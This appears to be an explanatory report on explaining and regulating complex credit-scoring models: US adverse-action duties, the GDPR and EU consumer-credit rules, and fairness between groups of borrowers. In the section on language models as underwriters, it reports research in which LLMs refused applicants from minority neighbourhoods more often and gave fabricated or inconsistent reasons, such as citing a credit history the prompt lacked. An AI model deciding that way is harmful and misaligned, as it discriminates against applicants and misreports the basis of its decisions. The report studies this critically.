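The disagreement must be easier to describe with a few variables than good credit scoring is. If the two sides disagree only about overdue accounts, one variable is enough to describe the disagreement, while accurate scoring may need hundreds. A simplicity rule does better when the disagreement is large and hard to describe, or when a simple model predicts almost as well as a complex one.

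The summary should therefore concentrate on the disagreement. A general summary uses the variables that best describe the model on average, so it may miss the part that worries the regulator. A targeted summary uses the variables most closely related to that worry. These are the variables that differ most between groups if the regulator is concerned about gaps between them.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 US borrowers who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was XGBoost with 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear regression with five. The table shows how much higher the approval rate was for majority applicants than for minority applicants, and the average squared error in predicting repayment.

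| Lender's model | Approval gap, percentage points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.6 | 0.093 |
| Simple | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Complex, limits on a general summary | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, limits on a targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.103 |

With a targeted summary, the complex model had a smaller gap and a smaller error than the simple one, so the lender and the regulator would both prefer it.

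The results for a recession are less clear. Blattner and colleagues assumed that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused would all default in a bad economy and all repay in a good one. Limits on a targeted summary reduced the complex model's error in the bad economy to 0.156, below the 0.196 of the lender's preferred simple model. But in the good economy the complex model's error was higher, at 0.125 against 0.104. The study assumes that the lender gives the good economy a weight of 80%, which makes the overall error 0.131 for the complex model and 0.123 for the simple one. The lender would therefore have reason to prefer the simple model.

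The comparison also uses a very simple model, a linear regression on five variables. This is much cruder than an additive model with ten curves, which Blattner and colleagues didn't test. Their results are a good argument against forcing lenders to use tiny models, but provide little evidence about a rule that allowed any additive model. The regulator would need to know its own ideal model well enough to set the limits. A summary of this kind is for supervisors and validators, so a refused applicant would still need reasons for their own case.

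### When the input is thousands of events

All of these methods assume that each input means something on its own, as income does. A transaction foundation model instead uses a history of payments, and Revolut's PRAGMA keeps up to 6,500 events for each customer. A single coffee or bus fare has almost no effect on the predicted probability of default, so a list of the most important events could be accurate without helping the customer understand the decision.

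The amount of computation is another obstacle. AlMarri and colleagues used a version of SHAP in which the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With the same settings and one input per event, explaining the result for one PRAGMA customer with a full history would take about 130,000 runs. A lender could instead sort the events into ten groups, such as wages, rent and gambling. Ten groups form only 1,024 combinations, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values. But the reasons produced would depend on how the lender chose the groups.

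It is also unclear how to leave a group out. If the lender deletes all of a customer's rent payments, the remaining history shows no spending on housing, and the network may react to that gap rather than to the loss of information about rent. If the lender replaces the payments with another customer's, the rent could exceed the customer's income.

Sometimes a model's decision depends on an event that didn't happen. If a customer's last wage payment came in May, the network may raise the probability of default because no payment arrived in June. SHAP can divide the prediction only among the events in the history, so it might attribute the extra risk to the May payment, even though that payment was a good sign when it arrived. A counterfactual such as "if your wages had continued" could express the reason better, but the lender would have to invent realistic payments for the missing months.

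When a lender turns a customer's history into learned features and gives them to boosted trees, as Nubank did in one of its tests, the features themselves can be hard to explain. Tree SHAP can quickly calculate that learned feature 37 added eight points to a customer's probability of default, but nobody designed that feature, and it may mix spending, timing and income in a way that has no name.

A lender can avoid this problem by using the network only for quantities that people can understand. Slope, a small-business lender, does this with the expected dates of recurring payments. A business owner can check a reason such as "a regular payment from your largest customer is three weeks late" against a bank statement and dispute it. But the lender gives up whatever else the network could have learned from the full history.

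## What must a lender tell a refused applicant?

A US lender must give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons for its decision, whatever kind of model it used. The federal consumer regulator withdrew its guidance on complex models in May 2025, but the duty comes from a statute and a regulation that still apply. Applicants in the European Union can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision, and the United Kingdom has similar safeguards. None of these laws forbids neural networks, but they make it risky for a lender to use one to refuse applicants if nobody can identify its inputs.

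### The US duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and gives refused applicants a right to reasons. According to the official text on GovInfo, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. It can send its reasons straight away, or send a notice that the applicant may ask for them within 60 days. The most important condition for complex models is that the statement must contain "the specific reasons", according to the copy of the Act on OpenJurist. The duty to give reasons also applies when a lender closes an account, cuts a credit limit or refuses to raise one.

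The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which sets out the details, and publishes official interpretations of it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

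When a lender relies on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain only the bureau's score, so they can't replace the lender's own reasons for the refusal. For example, a short credit history might have lowered the applicant's score, while the lender refused the application because of low income.

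An applicant's rights therefore depend partly on where the lender got the data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. If the lender bought the record from a credit bureau, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute it. If the lender got it from another outside source, such as a landlord, the sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* list only a right to ask in writing what kind of information it was.

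### One refusal, with good and bad reasons

Suppose Ana, who missed a payment and uses 80% of her card limits, applies to a US lender. The lender's boosted trees estimate her probability of default at 12%, above its 10% cut-off, so it refuses her. The table shows reasons the lender might put in its letter.

| Reason given | Sufficient? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment on a credit account in the past year | Yes | It is specific, and the model used it |
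| Proportion of card limits in use | Yes | The lender need not add that the proportion was too high |
| Excessive obligations in relation to income | No | The model never compared her debts with her income |
| Score below our minimum | No | Regulation B expressly rules this out |
| Information in your credit report | No | It gives the source of the reason but not the reason |

The lender has to give both of the sufficient reasons, because both were principal reasons for refusing her. Giving the third reason would be an easy mistake. None of the 23 ready-made reasons on the CFPB's longest sample form is about card use, and the closest is "excessive obligations". Appendix C warns lenders not to tick the closest box when it doesn't match the factor they used, so the lender should choose "other" and write in the real reason.

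A letter with both sufficient reasons would satisfy Regulation B, but it wouldn't tell Ana that much of her risk came from the combination of a missed payment and high card use. If she had used less of her card limits and the tree for that combination had added nothing, her PD would have been 7% and the lender would have accepted her. US law doesn't require the lender to tell her this.

Choosing the principal reasons also requires a comparison. Under the official interpretations, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who narrowly passed or the average among all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose a different lender uses the scorecard that gave Ana 580 points and has a pass mark of 590. The averages in this example are invented.

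| Factor | Ana's points | Average of those who just passed | Ana's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Ana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 15 | 8 | None | 12 | None |
| Card use | −20 | −16 | 4 | −5 | 15 |
| Missed payment | −15 | −2 | 13 | −3 | 12 |

The first method ranks the missed payment as the main reason, while the second ranks card use first. Ana's letter would list both reasons, so the difference does her no harm. With hundreds of factors, the choice of method could change which four the lender gives the applicant.

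The CFPB's two methods assume that each factor adds its own points to the score, which isn't true of boosted trees or neural networks. For these models, a lender can use SHAP with one of the same two groups as the reference population. The lender would then have to show that the tool is accurate for its model, since some tools in the FinRegLab study did no better than random choice.

### The circulars and their withdrawal

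The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. It also said that lenders can't defend themselves by claiming not to understand their own models. According to a footnote, after-the-fact explanations such as SHAP's are approximations, so a lender must be able to check their accuracy. The CFPB thought this might be impossible for some models.

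The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers how specific a lender's reasons must be. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague a reason. So would "purchasing history" if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, and the lender might have to disclose the type of shop or goods.

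The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents listed in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). In October 2026, the CFPB's web page for the 2023 circular showed only the title and the words "Content has been archived". The agency gave general reasons for the withdrawal, including a new policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on firms. It did not argue that either circular had misread the law, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

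Much of what the circulars contained also appears in rules that the withdrawal didn't touch:

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In force |
| Reasons must describe the factors actually scored | Official interpretations of Regulation B | In force |
| Lenders can't just tick the closest reason on a form | Appendix C to Regulation B | In force |
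| Lenders can't use an algorithm that prevents accurate reasons | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn |
| Lenders must be able to check after-the-fact explanations | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn |
| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn |

The fourth requirement follows almost directly from the first two. If a lender must give accurate reasons and can't, it breaks the law each time it refuses someone, with or without a circular. The withdrawal matters more for the last two requirements, because lenders now have more room to argue about how much testing and detail is enough.

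Lenders and consumer advocates disagree about how much weight the circulars deserved. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, an analysis for the financial industry, criticised the CFPB for issuing the 2022 circular without public comment and noted that lenders would be responsible even when another company supplied the model. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* stressed that the documents never had the force of law. Even before the withdrawal, the CFPB's own *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* said that circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties.

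The National Consumer Law Center, which advises lawyers who represent borrowers, argues that courts can still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive because the CFPB criticised none of it, and that a future director could restore them as easily as the current one withdrew them (NCLC, 2025). The official interpretations are harder to remove because the agency adopted them after public comment.

Both sides are right about the law, but the practical change is larger than the legal one. The CFPB announced that it would limit enforcement to what statutes require and would not prioritise action against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and bank supervisors can still act, and applicants can sue. But an applicant who receives a plausible but false reason has little way to find out, so private lawsuits are a weak substitute for a regulator that inspects models.

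The CFPB has since amended Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the changes that took effect on 21 July 2026 concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not the duty to give reasons.

Some new duties come from the states. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct errors. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules also cover those two activities. Showing all the data goes well beyond giving four reasons. For a model like Revolut's PRAGMA, it could mean sending the applicant thousands of account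 events.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates automated decisions rather than refusals specifically. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

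In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had given a lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

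A German court asked whether a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score. The Court of Justice held that it does if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's final step counted as a decision, the applicant would be unprotected, because the lender usually couldn't explain the score and the bureau wouldn't have to.

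The Court set no percentage for how often a lender must follow a score before Article 22 applies. A bank has a good argument that people make its decisions if its staff regularly depart from the score and record their reasons, but not if they approve whatever the model recommends. Some banks in the ECB's workshops counted explaining a decision to a customer as human involvement, which would be hard to defend under this ruling.

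### What "meaningful information" means

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court explained this phrase in February 2025 in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too weak. Austrian authorities and courts ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but it disclosed little, citing trade secrecy. A court in Vienna then asked the Court what the firm had to disclose and how to treat its trade secrets.

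The Court of Justice held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it could be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result.

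This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For Ana, it could be: "If you had used less than 70% of your card limits, our estimate of your risk would have been 7% and we would have approved the loan." That is more useful than the two short reasons that would satisfy US law.

The Court ruled that a firm can't refuse an explanation just by calling its model a trade secret, and that national law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance. But the customer has no automatic right to see the algorithm. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's and decides what the customer may see.

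### Human review of EU consumer loans

The Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) has applied through national law since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" loans, but not mortgages. Its rules on automated assessment have a lower threshold than Article 22 of the GDPR, because they apply whenever a credit assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. If a loan officer uses a score to help make a real decision, the directive's rules still apply even though Article 22 does not.

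The applicant can then ask the lender for:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to express their own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

The lender must tell refused applicants about these rights if it used automated processing. If it refused them because of data in a credit database, it must also identify the database and the categories of data it considered. Applicants must request the full explanation, which many probably won't do.

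How much a review helps an applicant depends on what the reviewer can see and change. If Ana's missed payment was a bank's error, a reviewer who can correct the record and run the model again can fix the mistake within minutes, but one who sees only a PD of 12% can do little except repeat the refusal. The directive therefore gives lenders a reason to choose a model whose results their own staff can examine and challenge, though it doesn't prescribe a type of model.

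The directive also bars lenders from using especially sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, to assess creditworthiness. Complying is easy when the model uses a table of chosen columns, but harder when it uses raw payment histories, because a payment to a clinic or a church can reveal the same facts. The lender would then have to filter out such payments and test whether the network could still infer the removed information.

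### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules on automated decisions that took effect in February 2026. A lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It can make significant decisions without human involvement on almost any lawful ground, provided it tells people about the decisions and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply if a decision relies even partly on especially sensitive data.

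The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in it, so a person's token approval doesn't remove the safeguards. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but don't have to follow them, because both came after the UK left the EU.

UK lenders, unlike US lenders, have no general duty to state the principal reasons for a refusal. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit reference agency's information must tell them so and identify the agency. An applicant who wants to know which information in the file caused the refusal has to use data protection rights to ask.

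### Can a deep model meet these duties?

A neural network that uses a table of named inputs can meet these requirements, since the better explanation tools in the FinRegLab study also worked on complex models. A lender that tests its tool, groups related inputs and keeps to one reference population can write a letter as specific as one based on a scorecard. Upstart has used complex models for US loans for years while subject to the duty to give reasons, so the duty hasn't kept such models off the market, but this doesn't show that the reasons in its letters were accurate.

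Even an accurate letter may explain little. Suppose a network estimates an applicant's PD at 20 points above the average, and SHAP divides the difference among 200 inputs, with the four largest adding two points each. A letter listing those four reasons would account for only eight of the 20 points, and the applicant could correct all four problems and still be refused. Combining inputs that describe the same problem would help, but some decisions rest on many small factors.

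The duties are much harder to meet with models that learn from raw transactions, because the features they learn may have no accurate name. Giving "account activity" as a reason is no more informative than giving "purchasing history". A reason such as "irregular wage payments" could work if the lender showed that changing those payments changes the result.

Regulation B requires a lender to give reasons based on the factors it actually used. A lender therefore can't refuse people with a neural network and take its reasons from a simpler model. Even a scorecard that usually agrees with the network could give a false reason in a particular case. Where a lender assesses applicants in two stages, the official interpretations require the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed.

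A lender could instead use the network only to approve applicants the scorecard would have refused. Everyone the lender refused would then have failed both models, so under the US rules it would probably still have to give reasons from both. To leave the network's reasons out of its refusal letters, the lender would have to use the network only to supply named inputs to another model, as Slope does with payment dates.

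## Do complex models treat groups of borrowers fairly?

A more accurate model can approve more people in every group and still widen the differences between groups. In the main study of US mortgages, White and Asian borrowers gained more from machine learning than Black and Hispanic borrowers did. Removing race from the inputs doesn't prevent this, because other inputs are correlated with race. A lender can often narrow the gap while losing little accuracy by comparing several models before choosing one. Since July 2026, the main US regulation on credit discrimination has given lenders less reason to look for these fairer models.

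Mortgage refusal rates differ widely by race and ethnicity even before complex models are involved. In 2023, US lenders refused conventional home-purchase mortgages to 16.6% of Black applicants, 12.0% of Hispanic White applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants, according to official data cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Differences in credit score, income, debt and loan size don't fully explain these gaps.

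### How race returns without being an input

Suppose two groups of applicants are equally large. In group B, 70% of people live in certain districts, compared with 30% in group A. The same percentages apply to working in a certain trade and to using a certain kind of bank. Someone with one of these characteristics has a 70% chance of belonging to group B. If the characteristics are unrelated within each group, someone with all three has a 93% chance. A model that raises the probability of default (PD) for this combination will mostly affect group B, even though it has no data on group membership.

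Deleting the district from the data helps less than it seems to, because the other two characteristics together still give an 84% chance. A transaction foundation model may have no single column to delete, because thousands of payments show where a customer shops, travels and sends money.

Correlation with race doesn't make an input a bad guide to risk. Income is correlated with race in the United States and also affects whether people can repay. A more accurate model can even widen the gap without inferring anyone's group, as in this invented example:

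| Income | Actual PD | PD from a straight-line model | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14% | 13% | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Middle | 5% | 7% | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| High | 2% | 1% | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A flexible model that learns the actual probabilities of default lowers group A's average estimate from 6.0% to 5.5% and raises group B's from 8.0% to 8.5%. Its estimates are more accurate for everyone, but the gap between the groups grows from two percentage points to three.

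In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tried to separate this effect of flexibility from the effect of a model indirectly inferring race. They compared logistic regression with a random forest, not a neural network, on nearly 10 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. The forest estimated a lower probability of default than the regression did for roughly two in three White and Asian borrowers, but for only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

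The researchers then simulated a competitive mortgage market under each model. With the forest, lenders approved slightly more people overall, and the approval gap between groups narrowed slightly. But interest rates differed more, both between groups and within them. Most of the change came from the forest's flexibility, so banning inputs that stand in for race would have removed only a small part of that change.

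These results come from a simulated market and from people who had already received a mortgage, so they too lack outcomes for refused applicants. They also measure the effect of moving from a simple model to a flexible one. Boosted trees are already flexible, so a lender that replaces them with a neural network could see a smaller effect on groups, or the opposite effect.

### Thin files make safe borrowers look risky

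Some people have thin credit files, with few accounts or a short history. Even a well-calibrated model overstates the risk of many safe borrowers among them, because it can't distinguish them from risky ones.

Suppose two groups are equally risky. In each, half the people have a PD of 5% and half a PD of 20%. The first group has full files, and a model puts 90% of each kind of borrower in the right category. The second group has thin files, and the model gets only 65% right. The people in the "safe" category are a mixture, so their average PDs are:

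- Full files: 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 20% = 6.5%
- Thin files: 0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 20% = 10.25%

A lender with a cut-off of 10% accepts half of the first group and nobody in the second.

Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) analysed US credit bureau records and found that a widely used credit score was between 5% and 10% less accurate for minority and low-income borrowers than for others. The main cause was the lack of information in these borrowers' files. Letting the scoring model use group membership would have made little difference. In the paper's simulation of the mortgage market, giving every group equally precise scores removed about half of the disparity in approval rates.

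Blattner and Nelson studied conventional credit scoring, not deep learning, but a neural network that uses the same thin credit files lacks the same information. To improve its estimates for borrowers with thin files, a lender needs other data about them.

### Wider access and unequal prices

Alternative data is information from outside the usual credit file, such as rent payments or bank transactions. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) sets out the case that this data could let people from disadvantaged groups show that they are creditworthy, and so make a model both more accurate and less discriminatory.

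Some of the most favourable figures come from Upstart, which supplied them to the CFPB under an agreement with the agency. The CFPB released them in 2019. Upstart's machine-learning model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and gender group tested. Applicants with FICO scores from 620 to 660 were about twice as likely to get a loan.

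Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Invisible Primes*, using data from a large online lender. Applicants would have been 70% more likely to be refused under a traditional model than under the lender's own. The lender's model mainly helped people who had low credit scores and short credit histories but rarely defaulted.

In both comparisons, the gains attributed to the model came partly from the data, and the lender supplied the traditional model used for comparison. The results are good evidence that scorecards miss sound borrowers, but weaker evidence about equality between groups. Suppose a lender approves 50% of one group and 35% of another, and both rates rise by 27%, to 63.5% and 44.5%. More people in both groups get loans, but the gap between the approval rates grows from 15 to 19 percentage points.

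Lenders can also treat approved borrowers unequally in the prices they charge. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compares mortgage borrowers who pose equal credit risk to the lender. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies created by Congress, buy a large share of US mortgages and take on the risk of default. In return, they charge a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same fee category therefore pose the same very small credit risk to the lender.

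Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates. Bartlett and colleagues estimated the extra cost at more than $450 million a year across these mortgages and those insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. Fintech lenders, which take applications online, had rate gaps similar to other lenders' on loans sold to the two companies and smaller gaps on some FHA loans. A 2019 draft had put the fintech gap about 40% lower than face-to-face lenders', so the published version gives less support to the idea that algorithms remove bias.

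Bartlett and colleagues couldn't observe the lenders' models, so their study is evidence about online lending, not neural networks. They suggested that a lender could judge risk correctly and still produce such gaps by charging more to people who are unlikely to compare offers. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) dispute part of the finding. They also found gaps in interest rates on FHA loans, but differences in discount points, the upfront payments that buy a lower rate, offset those gaps.

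### Language models as underwriters

The most direct evidence about deep learning comes from tests in which researchers ask language models to approve or refuse mortgages. Bowen and colleagues built 6,000 experimental applications from 1,000 real records, varying the stated race and credit score, and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo and other models. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than White applicants to get the same approval rate. Telling the models to use no bias almost eliminated the difference in approvals. Cook and Kazinnik, who also stated the applicant's race, found gaps larger than those in historical lending.

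Lenders wouldn't put an applicant's race in a prompt, so Agarwal and colleagues varied the neighbourhood instead. They took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents in five states. Each model assessed every application once as recorded and once with the neighbourhood's figures replaced by those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area whose relative income was within 10%. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. The table shows how many percentage points higher the refusal rate was with the minority neighbourhood's figures, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

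| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

Llama-3.1 produced the largest gap, 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. No instruction worked for every model. A general reminder to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points, so the simple instruction's success in the earlier test doesn't carry over to other models.

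Mistral's decisions hardly differed between the minority and White versions of an application, but its reasons did. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, its reasons included "other" for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the White versions. The finance-trained Llama model listed credit history as a reason more often for minority neighbourhoods in seven of the 15 combinations, although the prompt contained no credit history. A lender that put such a reason in an adverse action notice would make a false statement about the applicant.

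The experiment probably exaggerates what would happen at a real lender. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which is much closer to naming race than a postcode would be. It also left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little else to use. Real lenders had refused all the applications, and the researchers didn't use the prompt format the models were trained on. The four models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The results are a strong reason not to let an untested language model decide on loans, but they don't measure the bias of a network trained on repayment records.

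### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

US law has long recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended it. Courts examine a disparate-impact claim in three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a policy harms a protected group disproportionately.
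2. The lender shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that another policy would meet that need with less harm.

The third step matters most for complex models, because developers can build many models that predict about equally well but refuse different people. The two models below are invented examples, and each assesses 8,000 majority and 2,000 minority applicants.

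| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| Majority applicants approved | 4,800 (60%) | 4,680 (58.5%) |
| Minority applicants approved | 840 (42%) | 960 (48%) |
| Approval-rate ratio | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Defaults among approved loans | 282 (5.0%) | 288 (5.1%) |

The approval-rate ratio is the minority group's approval rate divided by the majority's. Many analysts treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, a threshold borrowed from employment law. Model 2 meets this threshold but results in six more defaults. If each loan is $10,000 and the loss given default (LGD) is 60%, those defaults cost $36,000 on $56.4 million of lending.

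*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that a lender can be liable if a refused applicant can produce an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups. In practice, applicants have neither the data nor the staff to build one. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) therefore argues that the law should require lenders to make reasonable efforts to look for an alternative themselves, because one almost always exists.

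A lender can search by retraining its model with different inputs and settings. It can also change what training rewards:

minimise prediction error + λ × gap in approval rates

A higher λ gives the gap more weight. The lender needs each past applicant's race or sex to measure the gap during training, but the finished model doesn't use this information. For loans other than mortgages, US lenders generally aren't allowed to ask for an applicant's race, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses, which makes the measured gap less certain.

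FinRegLab tested methods for reducing gaps between groups of borrowers alongside its comparison of explanation tools, on models that included neural networks. Automated searches reduced gaps more, and with less loss of accuracy, than the older practice of removing individual inputs. Similarly, in the card-lending experiment by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, limits on a complex model closed the approval gap.

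A search can also turn up a model that looks fairer only by chance. Suppose a lender tries 100 models that all have a true ratio of 0.75, and chance typically moves each measurement by 0.03. The best measured ratio will probably be about 0.82. The lender has to check its chosen model on applicants not used in the search before relying on the improvement.

Nobody has settled how much accuracy a lender must give up. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), few institutions apply rigid rules, but three working standards recur. A lender may accept an alternative model if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, within the current model's margin of error, or better than the previous model's. The choice of standard can determine whether a lender accepts an alternative. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, monitored Upstart's model under an agreement with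 the company and two advocacy groups. When the firm finished its work in 2024, it and Upstart had still not agreed on how much accuracy a lender must give up.

Critics of disparate impact also object on principle to choosing Model 2. A lender that chooses it refuses 120 majority applicants whom Model 1 would have accepted, and does so because of the effect on racial groups. The critics call this race-conscious decision-making. Supporters reply that Model 2 treats any two people with identical files identically, and that Model 1 was no more neutral a starting point.

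### The 2026 change to Regulation B

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers nearly all lending, to include an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB (2026) amended the regulation to state that the Act doesn't provide for this test, in a final rule issued on 22 April and effective from 21 July. Under the amended rule, a neutral input is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people.

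Under this rule, a lender would still break the law if it chose an input in order to exclude Black applicants. A lender that kept Model 1 because it was slightly more profitable would not break the law, even if it knew about Model 2.

The CFPB's argument rests mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that contain phrases about the effects of a practice, such as "otherwise adversely affect", and the CFPB finds no such phrase in the Act. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency also pointed out that the Supreme Court has not held that every anti-discrimination law allows these claims. The CFPB considered the text clear enough that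 it did not need to weigh the Act's purpose.

The National Fair Housing Alliance answers these points in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). It argues that "on the basis of" does cover effects, and that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report cites that case. Congress also amended the Act several times without removing the effects test, and bills to restrict the Act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997.

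The history is the stronger part of this reply. The employment law in *Griggs* contained the phrase "otherwise adversely affect", so comparing the wording partly supports the CFPB. Failed bills are weak evidence of what a law means, but these suggest that their sponsors thought the Act covered unintended effects.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the rule, most of them opposed, but adopted it as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the rule also severely weakens the agency's own enforcement, which once included a campaign against lenders that avoided minority neighbourhoods.

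The rule restricts another way to narrow gaps, the special-purpose credit programmes that lenders could set up for groups with poor access to loans. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for them.

### Lawsuits and the laws that remain

NFHA and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, test lenders' models for discrimination. They say they have lost work because lenders want fewer of these tests or none at all. The firms have a financial interest in the case, but their complaint is an early sign that some lenders look for fairer models only when the law gives them a reason to.

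The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect while the case continued. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the two sides will submit written arguments until 12 January 2027, the loser will likely appeal, and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026.

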